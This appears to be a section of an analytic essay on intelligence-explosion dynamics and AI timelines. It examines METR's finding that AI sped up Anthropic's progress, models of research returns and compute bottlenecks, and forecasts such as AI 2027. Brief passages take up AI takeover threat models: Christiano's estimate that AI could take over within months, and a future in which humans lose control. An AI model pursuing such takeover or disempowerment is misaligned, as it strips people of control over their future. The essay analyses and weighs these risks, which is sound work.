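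Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), giving a personal view that others at METR dispute, argues that this implies each researcher's output has more than doubled, provided that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a common economic model, output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the job. If that share is a third, eight times as much code doubles output, and if it is a half, output rises 2.8-fold. The assumption that a line of code has kept its value is the weak point, since an AI system that writes long-winded code produces more lines without raising output.

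Attributing 80 per cent to AI may also leave out an important input. Karthik Tadepalli points out that researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for final training runs. He uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress = L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is research labour, human or artificial, and C is the computing power available for research. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more computing power, because extra ideas are of little use if nobody can test them. When both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain and computing power for 45. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI after accounting for the added computing power.

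His result doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, since a company can buy chips for experiments without making its final runs grow any faster. One could reply that AI still caused the speed-up if its help made the extra chips worth buying. That is a fair account of what happened at Anthropic, but it doesn't help the case for an explosion, because every further purchase of chips needs money, power and a factory with spare capacity, while an algorithm can improve itself on existing hardware.

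The finding surprised people who follow the field closely, and some shortened their forecasts. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz, who was less surprised, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. But if progress stays at 1.9 times its old pace, it is still exponential, only steeper. An explosion requires the speed-up to keep growing as the models improve, and a year of data from one company isn't enough to establish that.

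### Experiments need chips

The most immediate obstacle to an explosion is that ideas about AI have to be tested. Many improvements seem promising in theory but do nothing in practice, or work in a small model but fail in a large one. If the number of AI researchers grows while the supply of chips stays the same, a company could have millions of them waiting to run experiments.

In Greenblatt's model, an explosion requires a higher r when the stock of chips is fixed. If A doubles, AI labour doubles, but research input rises only by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Growth therefore speeds up only if r exceeds 1/0.55, or about 1.8.

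Even this may be too favourable, because the model lets any amount of labour make up for scarce chips. An alternative keeps the same weights but treats the two inputs as much poorer substitutes:

progress = 1 / (0.55/L + 0.45/C)

The table shows how far research speeds up under each assumption if labour grows and computing power does not.

| Research labour multiplied by | If labour can replace chips fairly well | If labour replaces chips poorly |
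|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5× | 1.4× |
| 12 | 3.9× | 2.0× |
| 1,000 | 45× | 2.2× |

The two assumptions give nearly the same answer when labour doubles, but they differ by a factor of 20 when it increases a thousandfold, which is the range in which an explosion would happen. Modest speed-ups are therefore little help in deciding which assumption is right. The row for 12 is suggestive, since the staff's own estimate of their productivity would produce roughly METR's doubling if labour is a poor substitute for chips. But METR had good reasons to distrust the twelvefold figure, and the match may be a coincidence.

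Those who expect a fast loop can reasonably reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If doubling A halved the computing power needed for every experiment, the supply of experiments would keep up with the supply of researchers, and the bar would fall back to 1. Capable AI researchers might also choose their experiments better, catch errors before a run starts, and learn more from each result. A company can also move its people and agents to whatever is holding up the work.

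The strength of this reply depends on how large the experiments must be. Researchers can test a change to a small model on a few chips. But Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gain since the LSTM to changes whose value grew with scale. Researchers may have to run large experiments to discover that such a change matters, and these remain expensive even as everyone else's models grow.

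METR saw no significant bottleneck in Anthropic's algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view changed several times as more information came in, and it said it was not confident in the current one. The parts that Anthropic removed include the analysis behind this conclusion.

### Work that can't be shared out

Research output also grows more slowly than the number of researchers, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for results they need. If output rises only with the square root of their number, a company needs four times as many researchers to get twice as much done. In the growth model, r would then have to exceed 2 for growth to speed up, even with unlimited chips.

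Steps that have to happen in order also limit how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a project takes ten months, nine for coding and analysis and one for a training run. If AI made the coding and analysis instantaneous, the project would still take a month. Research would be ten times as fast, and adding more AI researchers couldn't make it faster unless they shortened the run. To make research 1.9 times as fast, AI has to remove only 47 per cent of the time it takes, but to make it 100 times as fast, AI has to remove 99 per cent. Further gains have to come from the steps that AI has sped up least.

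AI systems that do research have some advantages over a crowd of human researchers. A developer can run fewer copies at higher speed, which helps with sequential steps. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge, so a new copy needs no time to learn the job. Faster research also makes long training runs less attractive. Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would cut the best length for a run from 8.6 months to just under five, by the same reasoning that gave the 8.6-month figure.

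Judgement may be harder to speed up than any training run. Anthropic told METR that AI contributes mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If people still have to choose the direction of research, they will limit its pace, much as the training run does in the example. Nobody has shown that AI can't learn to make these choices, and if it does, that limit will go away too.

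### Whether ideas get harder too quickly

Economists have good evidence that ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues showed in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of components on a chip took more than 18 times as much research effort in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Sceptics often cite this as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion.

But falling research productivity isn't enough to stop explosive growth. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about every two years, or 21 to 22 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, which is just over four doublings. That is about five doublings of density for each doubling of effort, so r was about 5. With those returns, growth would have exploded if denser chips had directly produced more chip researchers. But chips couldn't do the research, and new designs still had to be made in factories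 that take years to build.

For AI algorithms, the returns seem to be much closer to the threshold. OpenAI's research compute grew about 2.7-fold in 2025, judging by its projected spending and allowing for better chips. If efficiency improved 1.6-fold a year, as in Gundlach's contest with small models, r would be about 0.5. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.8-fold would make r about 1, and the sixfold estimate from Ho and colleagues would make it about 1.8. These estimates put r on both sides of the threshold between fading and explosive growth. The calculation is crude. The number of researchers probably grew more slowly than their computing power, which would raise all three values of r, while any efficiency gains that came from scale rather than research would lower them.

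In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published six weeks before METR's assessment, Ramez Naam (2026) estimated that the feedback loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On the simplest reading, each unit of progress now brings about 0.1 to 0.2 units of further progress, which in turn brings smaller gains. Together these add 11 to 25 per cent to the original progress before the effect dies out.

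He expected AI to keep improving very fast compared with almost any other technology. But he doubted there would be an explosion, because he thought that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing. This could explain how researchers can feel that AI has transformed their work while progress measured outside the company hardly speeds up.

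METR's data weaken one part of Naam's case. He saw no sign of runaway acceleration, but there is now a sign of some acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark scores, though not of the runaway kind. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the rise from 1 to 1.9, its extra help now produces about 38 per cent of Anthropic's progress on those benchmarks. With Tadepalli's correction, the figure is below 24 per cent, not far above the top of Naam's range. These percentages measure something slightly different from the strength of Naam's loop, but none comes close to the 100 per cent at which progress would sustain itself.

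But today's figures are for AI used as an assistant, and the feedback loop gets stronger as AI takes over more of the work. Naam acknowledges that he may be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and he asks for better data.

### Chalmers and Thorstad

Philosophers have argued over whether such growth could continue far beyond the human level. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), David Chalmers set out Good's argument in steps. People will build human-level AI. That AI, or people using it, will build AI+, which is more intelligent than any human. AI+ will lead to AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

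Everything after the first step depends on an assumption he calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, 25 generations bring more than a tenfold gain. But if the improvement halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then to 2.5, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, however many generations follow.

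Chalmers considered diminishing returns of this kind and thought they were unlikely to set in early. He argued that small differences in ability can have large effects, giving the example that Alan Turing helped invent the computer while an average person designs nothing of importance.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because intelligence alone doesn't explain the difference. Turing had years of mathematical training and built on other people's work in logic. The comparison also covers only one step, from the average person to an exceptional one, and nobody has observed whether the same advantage holds at the tenth step beyond Turing.

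In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad disputes the claim that the intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude greater than that of people. He thinks such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that its defenders have offered little. Quick early progress wouldn't be enough, because growth would have to keep accelerating for a long time while ideas become harder to find, the slowest part of the process holds back the rest, and physical limits on energy and materials come closer. He adds that exponential growth in hardware has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess.

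The last of these points is the easiest to answer, because chess ratings are built so that each equal increase multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. Linear growth in the rating is therefore exponential growth in the odds, as it is with the ECI. Harder ideas and slow steps are obstacles, but whether they stop the growth depends on r and on how well AI labour can replace chips. Thorstad is right that nobody has shown these quantities to be favourable over many orders of magnitude, and a doubling of the pace at one company doesn't show it.

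Naam's conclusion weakens the claim that machines will replace humans less than it weakens the claim he set out to refute, because a machine can take over a person's job without being orders of magnitude more intelligent than that person. Noah Smith, the economist who published Naam's essay on his blog, is agnostic about an explosion but thinks AI is improving so quickly that it will probably be strongly superhuman in most respects before long either way.

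With r at 0.5, the growth model gives a fourfold improvement in a little over four years, but a thousandfold improvement takes 1,400 years. A feedback loop that weakens could therefore still carry machines past the human level if they start close enough to it. The improvement needed is uncertain by several orders of magnitude, as the attempts to measure the brain in FLOP showed.

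## From growth rates to dates

A date for human-level AI depends on how fast effective compute grows and on the gap, the factor by which it still has to grow before machines reach the human level:

years left = log(gap) / log(yearly growth)

To call human-level AI "imminent" is to claim that this number is small.

The table starts from Genewein and colleagues' tenfold growth rate. If spending on chips stopped growing, their factors for hardware (1.5) and algorithms (3) would still multiply to 4.5. If computing power stopped growing altogether, only the factor of 3 for algorithms would remain.

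| Gap in effective compute | Years at 10× | Years at 4.5× (investment stalls) | Years at 3× (algorithms only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^2 | 2 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| 10^4 | 4 | 6.1 | 8.4 |
| 10^6 | 6 | 9.2 | 12.6 |
| 10^8 | 8 | 12.2 | 16.8 |

If "soon" means within ten years, tenfold growth a year is enough to close a gap of up to a factor of ten billion. At 4.5-fold a year, the largest gap that can be closed is a factor of about 3.4 million, and at threefold, about 59,000. Even these slower rates may be too high, because some of the gain from algorithms seems to come from growth in scale.

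The growth rate can also change. Suppose growth stays at tenfold a year until the end of 2030 and then falls to 4.5-fold. A gap of 10^4 still closes in about four years, but a gap of 10^8 takes about ten years instead of eight. If growth falls to threefold, the larger gap takes more than twelve years. A forecaster who expects such a slowdown should therefore think that human-level AI will probably come either within a few years or much later.

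### The number nobody has measured

Doubling the gap or halving the growth rate, both measured in orders of magnitude, doubles the wait. Researchers argue mostly about the rate, because they can measure it. Depending on their estimates for algorithms, effective compute grows anywhere from 6-fold to 225-fold a year, or 0.8 to 2.4 orders of magnitude, so the longest wait is three times the shortest for the same gap.

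The size of the gap is at least as uncertain. With Alexander's corrections, the biological anchors imply a gap of between five and six orders of magnitude. But the number of synapses that one parameter can replace is unknown, and that uncertainty alone can shift the compute requirement by four orders of magnitude. If McCarthy was right that ideas are missing, no amount of compute will close the gap.

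A rate without a gap gives no date at all. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, extend the doubling of task lengths every seven months and conclude that AI in 2030 will be roughly 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 and 200 times as capable as GPT-5. To learn from this when machines could do a lawyer's job, one would have to know how many times GPT-5's capability the job requires, and nobody does. (O'Neill and his colleagues add that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks.)

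Professional forecasters have the same difficulty. The AI Futures Project, a small AI forecasting group, used to estimate from METR's time horizons when there would be an Automated Coder, its term for AI so capable that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that this method had "huge weaknesses". They didn't know what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or even whether any finite one would be enough.

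They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. They estimate how long (uplift − 1) takes to double, so going from a 1.5-fold to a 2-fold speed-up counts as one doubling. This is a better measure because it concerns the work AI is supposed to take over. Someone still has to judge how much uplift would make the engineers dispensable.

### How well trends have predicted technology

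Even a forecaster who knew the gap would need to know how far to trust the trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this on other technologies. They let y be the logarithm of a technology's cost and assume that it follows a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average change per year, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. In a random walk, each year's change starts from wherever the cost ended up the year before, so the shocks accumulate. People who fit a straight line to such data usually assume instead that a bad year is a temporary departure from the line.

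A forecaster who has observed m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead should expect this squared error:

expected squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the last bracket comes from the accumulating shocks. The τ²/m comes from estimating the drift from only m years of data, since a small error in the slope adds to the forecast's error every year. The fraction (m − 1)/(m − 3) accounts for the need to estimate K as well.

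Farmer and Lafond then tested the formula on past records of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and milk. At each date they used only the previous five yearly changes to estimate the drift, then forecast up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They could explain the difference by assuming that each year's shock partly carries over into the next.

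This is good evidence that exponential trends are worth extrapolating. Some of the trends broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. For forecasts up to 11 years ahead, Farmer and Lafond found no significant tendency to expect progress too early. They also think trends are worth using alongside expert opinion, which can stay wrong for a long time. Forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power, for example, were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

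They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs hadn't clearly fallen, including nuclear power. This makes the method look somewhat more reliable than it is, because a forecaster looking at a new technology doesn't yet know whether its costs will fall. They also studied unit costs, so their results apply more directly to the price of computing than to the size of training runs, which depends mostly on how much companies choose to spend.

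### A short series and a fast trend

AI forecasters usually have few years of data. Suppose effective compute has grown tenfold a year on average over five years, and that yearly growth has a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of two (an invented figure). Farmer and Lafond's basic formula then gives the following ranges, each with an 80 per cent chance of containing the true value.

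| Years ahead | Expected growth | 80 per cent band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10× | 3× to 32× |
| 2 | 100× | 17× to 590× |
| 5 | 100,000× | 3,500× to 2.8 million× |
| 10 | 10 billion× | 30 million× to 3.3 trillion× |

After ten years, the top of the band is about 100,000 times the bottom. Genewein and colleagues warn that with growth this fast, the median forecast may not be very informative for decision-makers.

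The dates are less uncertain than the amounts. If the gap is 10^5, the top of the band reaches it after 3.8 years and the bottom after 6.9. With these numbers, the date depends more on whether the gap is 10^2 or 10^8 than on how the trend continues.

But a scatter of 0.3 is probably too low. Farmer and Lafond found that the technologies that improved fastest also improved most erratically. Their fitted line would give a technology that improves tenfold a year a scatter of about 0.77 orders of magnitude. A gap of 10^5 could then take anywhere from 2.6 to 13 years to close. This estimate extrapolates far beyond their data, in which the fastest technology, DNA sequencing, improved about 2.3-fold a year, but it suggests that AI is unlikely to follow its trend as steadily as polystyrene did.

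Forecasters who use only the years since reasoning models appeared in September 2024 have an even harder problem. They have only two yearly changes, and the formula gives no finite expected error when m is 3 or below. Counting every new model instead of every year gives a better estimate of how noisy the series is, but it barely improves the estimate of drift, which in a random walk depends only on the first and last points.

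Extrapolating from something other than time may not make forecasts much more accurate either. Under Wright's law, costs fall as total production grows. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on this law with those based on a simple time trend, and finds that in the vast majority of cases both err in the same direction and by a similar amount. Forecasters who plot AI capability against compute may make much the same errors as those who plot it against time, since compute has risen over time.

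### Forecasts after METR's assessment

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's figures to mean that AI now speeds up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold. They expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. An SAR is roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than rely on the world's best human researchers without AI. They put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

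They tried several methods:

| What they extrapolated | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| Research taste (skill at choosing what to investigate), in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-ups that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's figures on how far its research tasks are automated | Late 2027 |
| The growing speed-up from each extra point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
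| The project's own simulations, keeping only those that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its staff report about themselves. If Anthropic's recent gains turn out to be a temporary jump, several of these dates will move together.

The February date is the most fragile. The forecasters produced it by running their model many times and discarding every simulation in which AI's contribution to the pace didn't match METR's estimate. Three months earlier, even under its most aggressive assumptions, the model had given a less than 4 per cent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. When something so unlikely seems to happen, the model may be wrong, in which case the few remaining simulations are a poor guide to next year. The measurement may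 also be wrong. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3, and if AI caused 80 per cent of that, its contribution would be a factor of 1.24. The forecasters acknowledge part of this problem. They list possible reasons why their model failed, and they show that the predicted date gets later when they also require a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, by contrast, found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one. Either Anthropic is now speeding up much more than OpenAI, or the two measures differ in ways that outsiders can't see.

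Other people who follow AI closely also shortened their forecasts, or at least sounded more alarmed. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, said in a personal capacity that there was "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Lifland moved his median forecast for an SAR from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and thinks some people are overreacting to news they should have expected.

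Someone can think there is a reasonable chance of disaster by May and still put the most likely date several years later. According to Mother Jones, most people even in the AI safety community think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. The community is also small (Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR), so its members' forecasts are not independent.

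### What has to arrive by the date

Larger panels give much later dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median forecast for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with excellent records of predicting world events. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast in July 2026 was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2023 and got a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

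| Forecast | What has to arrive | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI system | 2032 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts) |
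| AI Impacts, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

Differences in definition explain some of the spread. An AI that replaces AI researchers needs a much narrower set of abilities than one that replaces accountants, teachers and judges. Sarma and colleagues add that the wording of a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

The 69-year gap between the two AI Impacts dates is harder to justify. Sarma and colleagues attribute it to the time the economy needs to deploy the machines. But both survey questions are about what machines could do, whether or not employers have adopted them. If machines can do every task better than people, they can do every job, so a consistent respondent would give nearly the same date for both. The gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view, and that neither date deserves much weight.

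Definitions also don't explain the largest disagreement among the forecasts of 2026. The AI Futures Project's white-collar milestone requires AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is at least as demanding as the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. Yet the project gives it a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, more than twenty years before the institute's median. The Metaculus question about a general AI system even includes a robotics test, and its date is still 18 years earlier than the experts'.

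Removing the forecasts' assumptions wouldn't close the gap between them either. The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so its dates would be later if it allowed for one. But the institute's median of 2050 also rests on an assumption, that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gives that an 80 per cent chance, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly half of that, or 40 per cent, and the experts' median would be later too without the assumption.

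Some of the difference is due to timing, because the institute surveyed its panel in April and May, before METR's assessment and the release of several major models. The rest is probably real disagreement about the size of the gap and what will slow the growth. If effective compute grows tenfold a year until the end of 2030 and then threefold a year, it will have grown by between 13 and 14 orders of magnitude by 2050. Anyone who accepts those rates and the experts' date must think the gap is enormous, or that something other than compute is missing. On the same assumptions, the Metaculus date of 2032 implies a gap of only about five orders of magnitude.

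Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisation with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. More measurements of the growth rate are unlikely to settle a disagreement about the gap.

### Dates that came too early

The same formula can be used to calculate how many years off Kurzweil's and Moravec's hardware predictions were. In 2020, $1,000 bought a tenth of the computing power that Moravec thought a brain needed. If computing power per dollar grows by 49 per cent a year, the rate Epoch AI measures, that gap closes in just under six years, in about 2026, well within the decade he named. Kurzweil's prediction had a 2,000-fold shortfall, which takes 19 years to close at the same rate, so the machine he expected by around 2020 should arrive in about 2039.

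Predictions of machine intelligence have done worse, mostly because forecasters underestimated how far machines had to go. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody built one. Vinge's thirty-year forecast expired in 2023, though his outer limit of 2030 hasn't passed. Moravec's ten-year estimate from the 1970s assumed an Apollo-scale effort, which no government made. The dates in his later forecasts and Kurzweil's 2029 date for the software haven't arrived yet.

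### Grading *AI 2027*

The best-known recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). In it, AI agents improve gradually until 2026, then become good enough at coding to greatly speed up AI research, and AI passes the human level in mid-2027. The forecasters had some credibility because in 2021 Kokotajlo had described the next five years of AI with surprising accuracy. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists his mistakes. He expected a flood of AI-generated propaganda that didn't appear, and he predicted that American limits on chip exports to China and AI's first win over people at the board game Diplomacy would come one to three years later than they did.

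The title gave the group's most likely single year, 2027, but many readers took it as the date the group expected. The group's medians were later. The most likely year and the median differ when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. If someone gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance and spreads the rest thinly over the following thirty years, 2027 is their most likely year, even though they think AI will probably arrive later.

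Graders have reached opposite verdicts on how the scenario is doing:

- *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review of its predictions for mid-2025, found progress about a month behind.
- The forecasters' own review put progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. But as Second Thoughts points out, this figure mostly reflects things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The speed-up from AI in research was only 17 per cent of the prediction. The leading companies' revenue was at 80 per cent, and has since overtaken the scenario.
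- In November 2026, Lifland and his colleagues calculated from METR's estimate that AI's speed-up of research was five months *ahead* of the scenario.
- Naam finds that AI can complete far shorter tasks inside OpenAI and Google than the scenario predicts, and that the difference is growing.

The verdict depends mostly on what the grader measures. The research speed-up matters most, because the scenario's later events follow from it, but it is also the hardest to measure. The AI Futures Project thinks the 17 per cent may be too harsh. When the group wrote the scenario, METR hadn't yet published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down, so the group set its starting point for early 2025 too high. The claim of being five months ahead is also uncertain, because it rests on one assessment of one company.

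The group has since moved its dates both later and earlier. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind the scenario had. The next month, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, citing The Guardian, reported that the group now expected superintelligence in 2034. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that by April, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The November update then brought the SAR forward to 2027.

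It is a good sign when forecasters move their dates both earlier and later, since this suggests they are responding to evidence. But a plan that is harder to change than the forecast shouldn't rely heavily on a date that moves by several years within one year.

### Dates that came too late

Recent short-range forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and eighteen. The Forecasting Research Institute has similarly concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert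 on its own panel is substantially underestimating progress.

Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts show how a careful observer can make this mistake. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability of an early date, partly because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast. He thought AI was unlikely to complete month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability by the start of 2028. A year later, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he wrote that he had misjudged software tasks whose results are easy to check. He had expected AI's time horizon on these to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it was about twenty times as long. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, he thinks the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's. Naam's gap is close to this size after allowing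 for how much faster experts work on a familiar project, though Greenblatt doesn't see the gap growing rapidly.

Forecasters have also been slow to correct their mistakes. O'Neill and colleagues report that Metaculus's median date for a general AI system was 2062 in 2020 and 2032 in April 2026, so the expected wait fell from 42 years to 6 in only six years. AI Impacts' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task also moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart. Forecasters who see their dates keep moving earlier should move them far enough now that the next revision is as likely to be later as earlier.

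The record of the last 18 months supports people who expect fast progress, but it mainly tests their beliefs about the rate, because most of their forecasts concerned benchmark scores, revenue and other measurable trends. A forecaster can predict every benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about how far those scores are from a machine that can do everyone's job. Sarma and colleagues note that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check its methods against. The few forecasts of human-level AI that have come due, such as Good's, were too early.

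## From capable machines to replaced humans

A correct date for human-level AI would show only when machines could do what people do, not when they would replace people. Premise 6 is the further claim that machines then replace people, and "replacement" can mean at least five different things.

| Sense of "replacement" | What it requires besides capability |
|---|---|
| Machines do a task | The machine is cheap and reliable enough, and someone is willing and allowed to use it |
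| A job disappears | Machines take over nearly all of its tasks, and employers find no new ones for the people who did it |
| Human labour stops being needed | Machines do all essential work, including physical work, and there are enough of them |
| Humans lose control over collective decisions | Governments and companies stop responding to people, who can't win their influence back |
| Humans cease to exist | Something kills people or takes away what they need to live |

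The table lists senses of replacement from mild to severe, but replacement in one sense needn't lead to replacement in the next. Cash machines took over counting banknotes, yet American banks employed more tellers in 2010 than in 1980, according to the economist James Bessen. People might stop working altogether and still vote on how to use what the machines produce. They could also lose control without dying or even becoming poor. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any real say in the direction of civilisation.

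### A million times human capacity

El Louadi and Ben Romdhane argue directly from computation to the severe senses of replacement. Their hypothetical machine, with an IQ above 1,000, would have a million times the problem-solving capacity of humans, which would leave humans with 0.0001 per cent of the total.

They don't specify whether the machine is a million times as capable as one person or as all of humanity. If it's one person, the machine matches a million people, and humanity's 8 billion still have 99.99 per cent of the total capacity. To leave humanity with 0.0001 per cent, the machine would have to be a million times as capable as everyone put together. Running 8,000 copies of the weaker machine would match humanity's capacity, but the outcome would then depend on how many chips there are to run them.

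The IQ figure doesn't help. IQ has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a score of 1,000 is 60 standard deviations above the average. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in 10^700 would score that high. IQ also only ranks people relative to each other. It doesn't measure how many times more problems one person can solve than another, so no score converts into "a million times".

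Even a correct estimate of machines' share of computation wouldn't measure their share of power. By Moravec's estimate of how slowly people calculate, a single H100 chip does more arithmetic in a second than all of humanity could do in a day, yet it has no power over anyone. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane compare a superintelligence's attitude to people with people's attitude to ants, but this comparison undermines their argument, because ants have about seven times as many neurons as humanity. Biologists estimate that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, with roughly 250,000 neurons each.

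Ants have little power because they don't pool their brainpower to make plans for the whole world. Among people, power also depends on property, law, weapons and other people's cooperation. A company's dozen directors have a tiny share of its brainpower, but they decide what it does because its employees and the courts accept their decisions.

People displaced many stronger animals by out-planning them, and machines that were far better at winning money, votes or wars could gain power over people. But anyone who predicts this has to explain how machines would go from doing computations to making the decisions.

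### Cheap machine work

Of the ways capable machines could come to replace humans, falling prices require the fewest assumptions about future machines. If the price of a billion-dollar workload falls to under $1,000 in ten years, as Genewein and colleagues calculate, almost anyone will be able to afford work that only a few companies can afford now. One of their examples is moving a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks. They expect such work to become a commodity, with standard products and interchangeable suppliers.

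They warn that newer and more expensive models may be needed, that AI companies might spend the additional compute on research instead of serving customers, and that many tasks may still need people.

This makes a good case for replacement in the first sense, but a job usually combines many tasks. Suppose machines take over 80 per cent of a job's tasks at almost no cost, so that each worker can produce five times as much. If lower prices lead customers to buy five times as much, employers need as many workers as before, but if customers buy only twice as much, employers need 60 per cent fewer. We can't predict which will happen from the growth in compute, because it depends on customer demand.

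Prices may also stay too high longer than the fourfold rate suggests. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, cite research on tasks that computer vision could already do. It found that people would remain cheaper for some of this work for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. At the fourfold rate, the cost would fall as far in half the time, and a general-purpose model may avoid the cost of building a separate system for each use. But compute is only part of what an employer pays for automation, and the other costs may fall more slowly.

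### Work after human-level AI

The economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, has worked out what would happen to wages if people's labour stopped being necessary. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, makes two assumptions. Developers learn how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and the supply of compute grows without limit. For each kind of work, he writes

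X = L + Q/α

X is the amount of work done, L is human labour, Q is the compute devoted to that work, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of labour. Today α is infinite for many kinds of work because no amount of compute would replace the human labour.

Restrepo then divides work into two types. The economy can't keep growing without more "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy or food. It can keep growing with a fixed amount of "supplementary" work, which might include live performance, crafts and hospitality. He shows that machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. If people kept one kind of bottleneck work to themselves, the amount of it would stay fixed while everything else grew, which would hold back the whole economy. People may keep some supplementary work.

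Once machines can do the bottleneck work, a person is worth the compute they save:

wage = A × α

A is the output that one more unit of compute produces, and α now refers to the worker's most compute-intensive task. Supplementary work pays less than this limit because, at a higher wage, using machines instead would be worthwhile.

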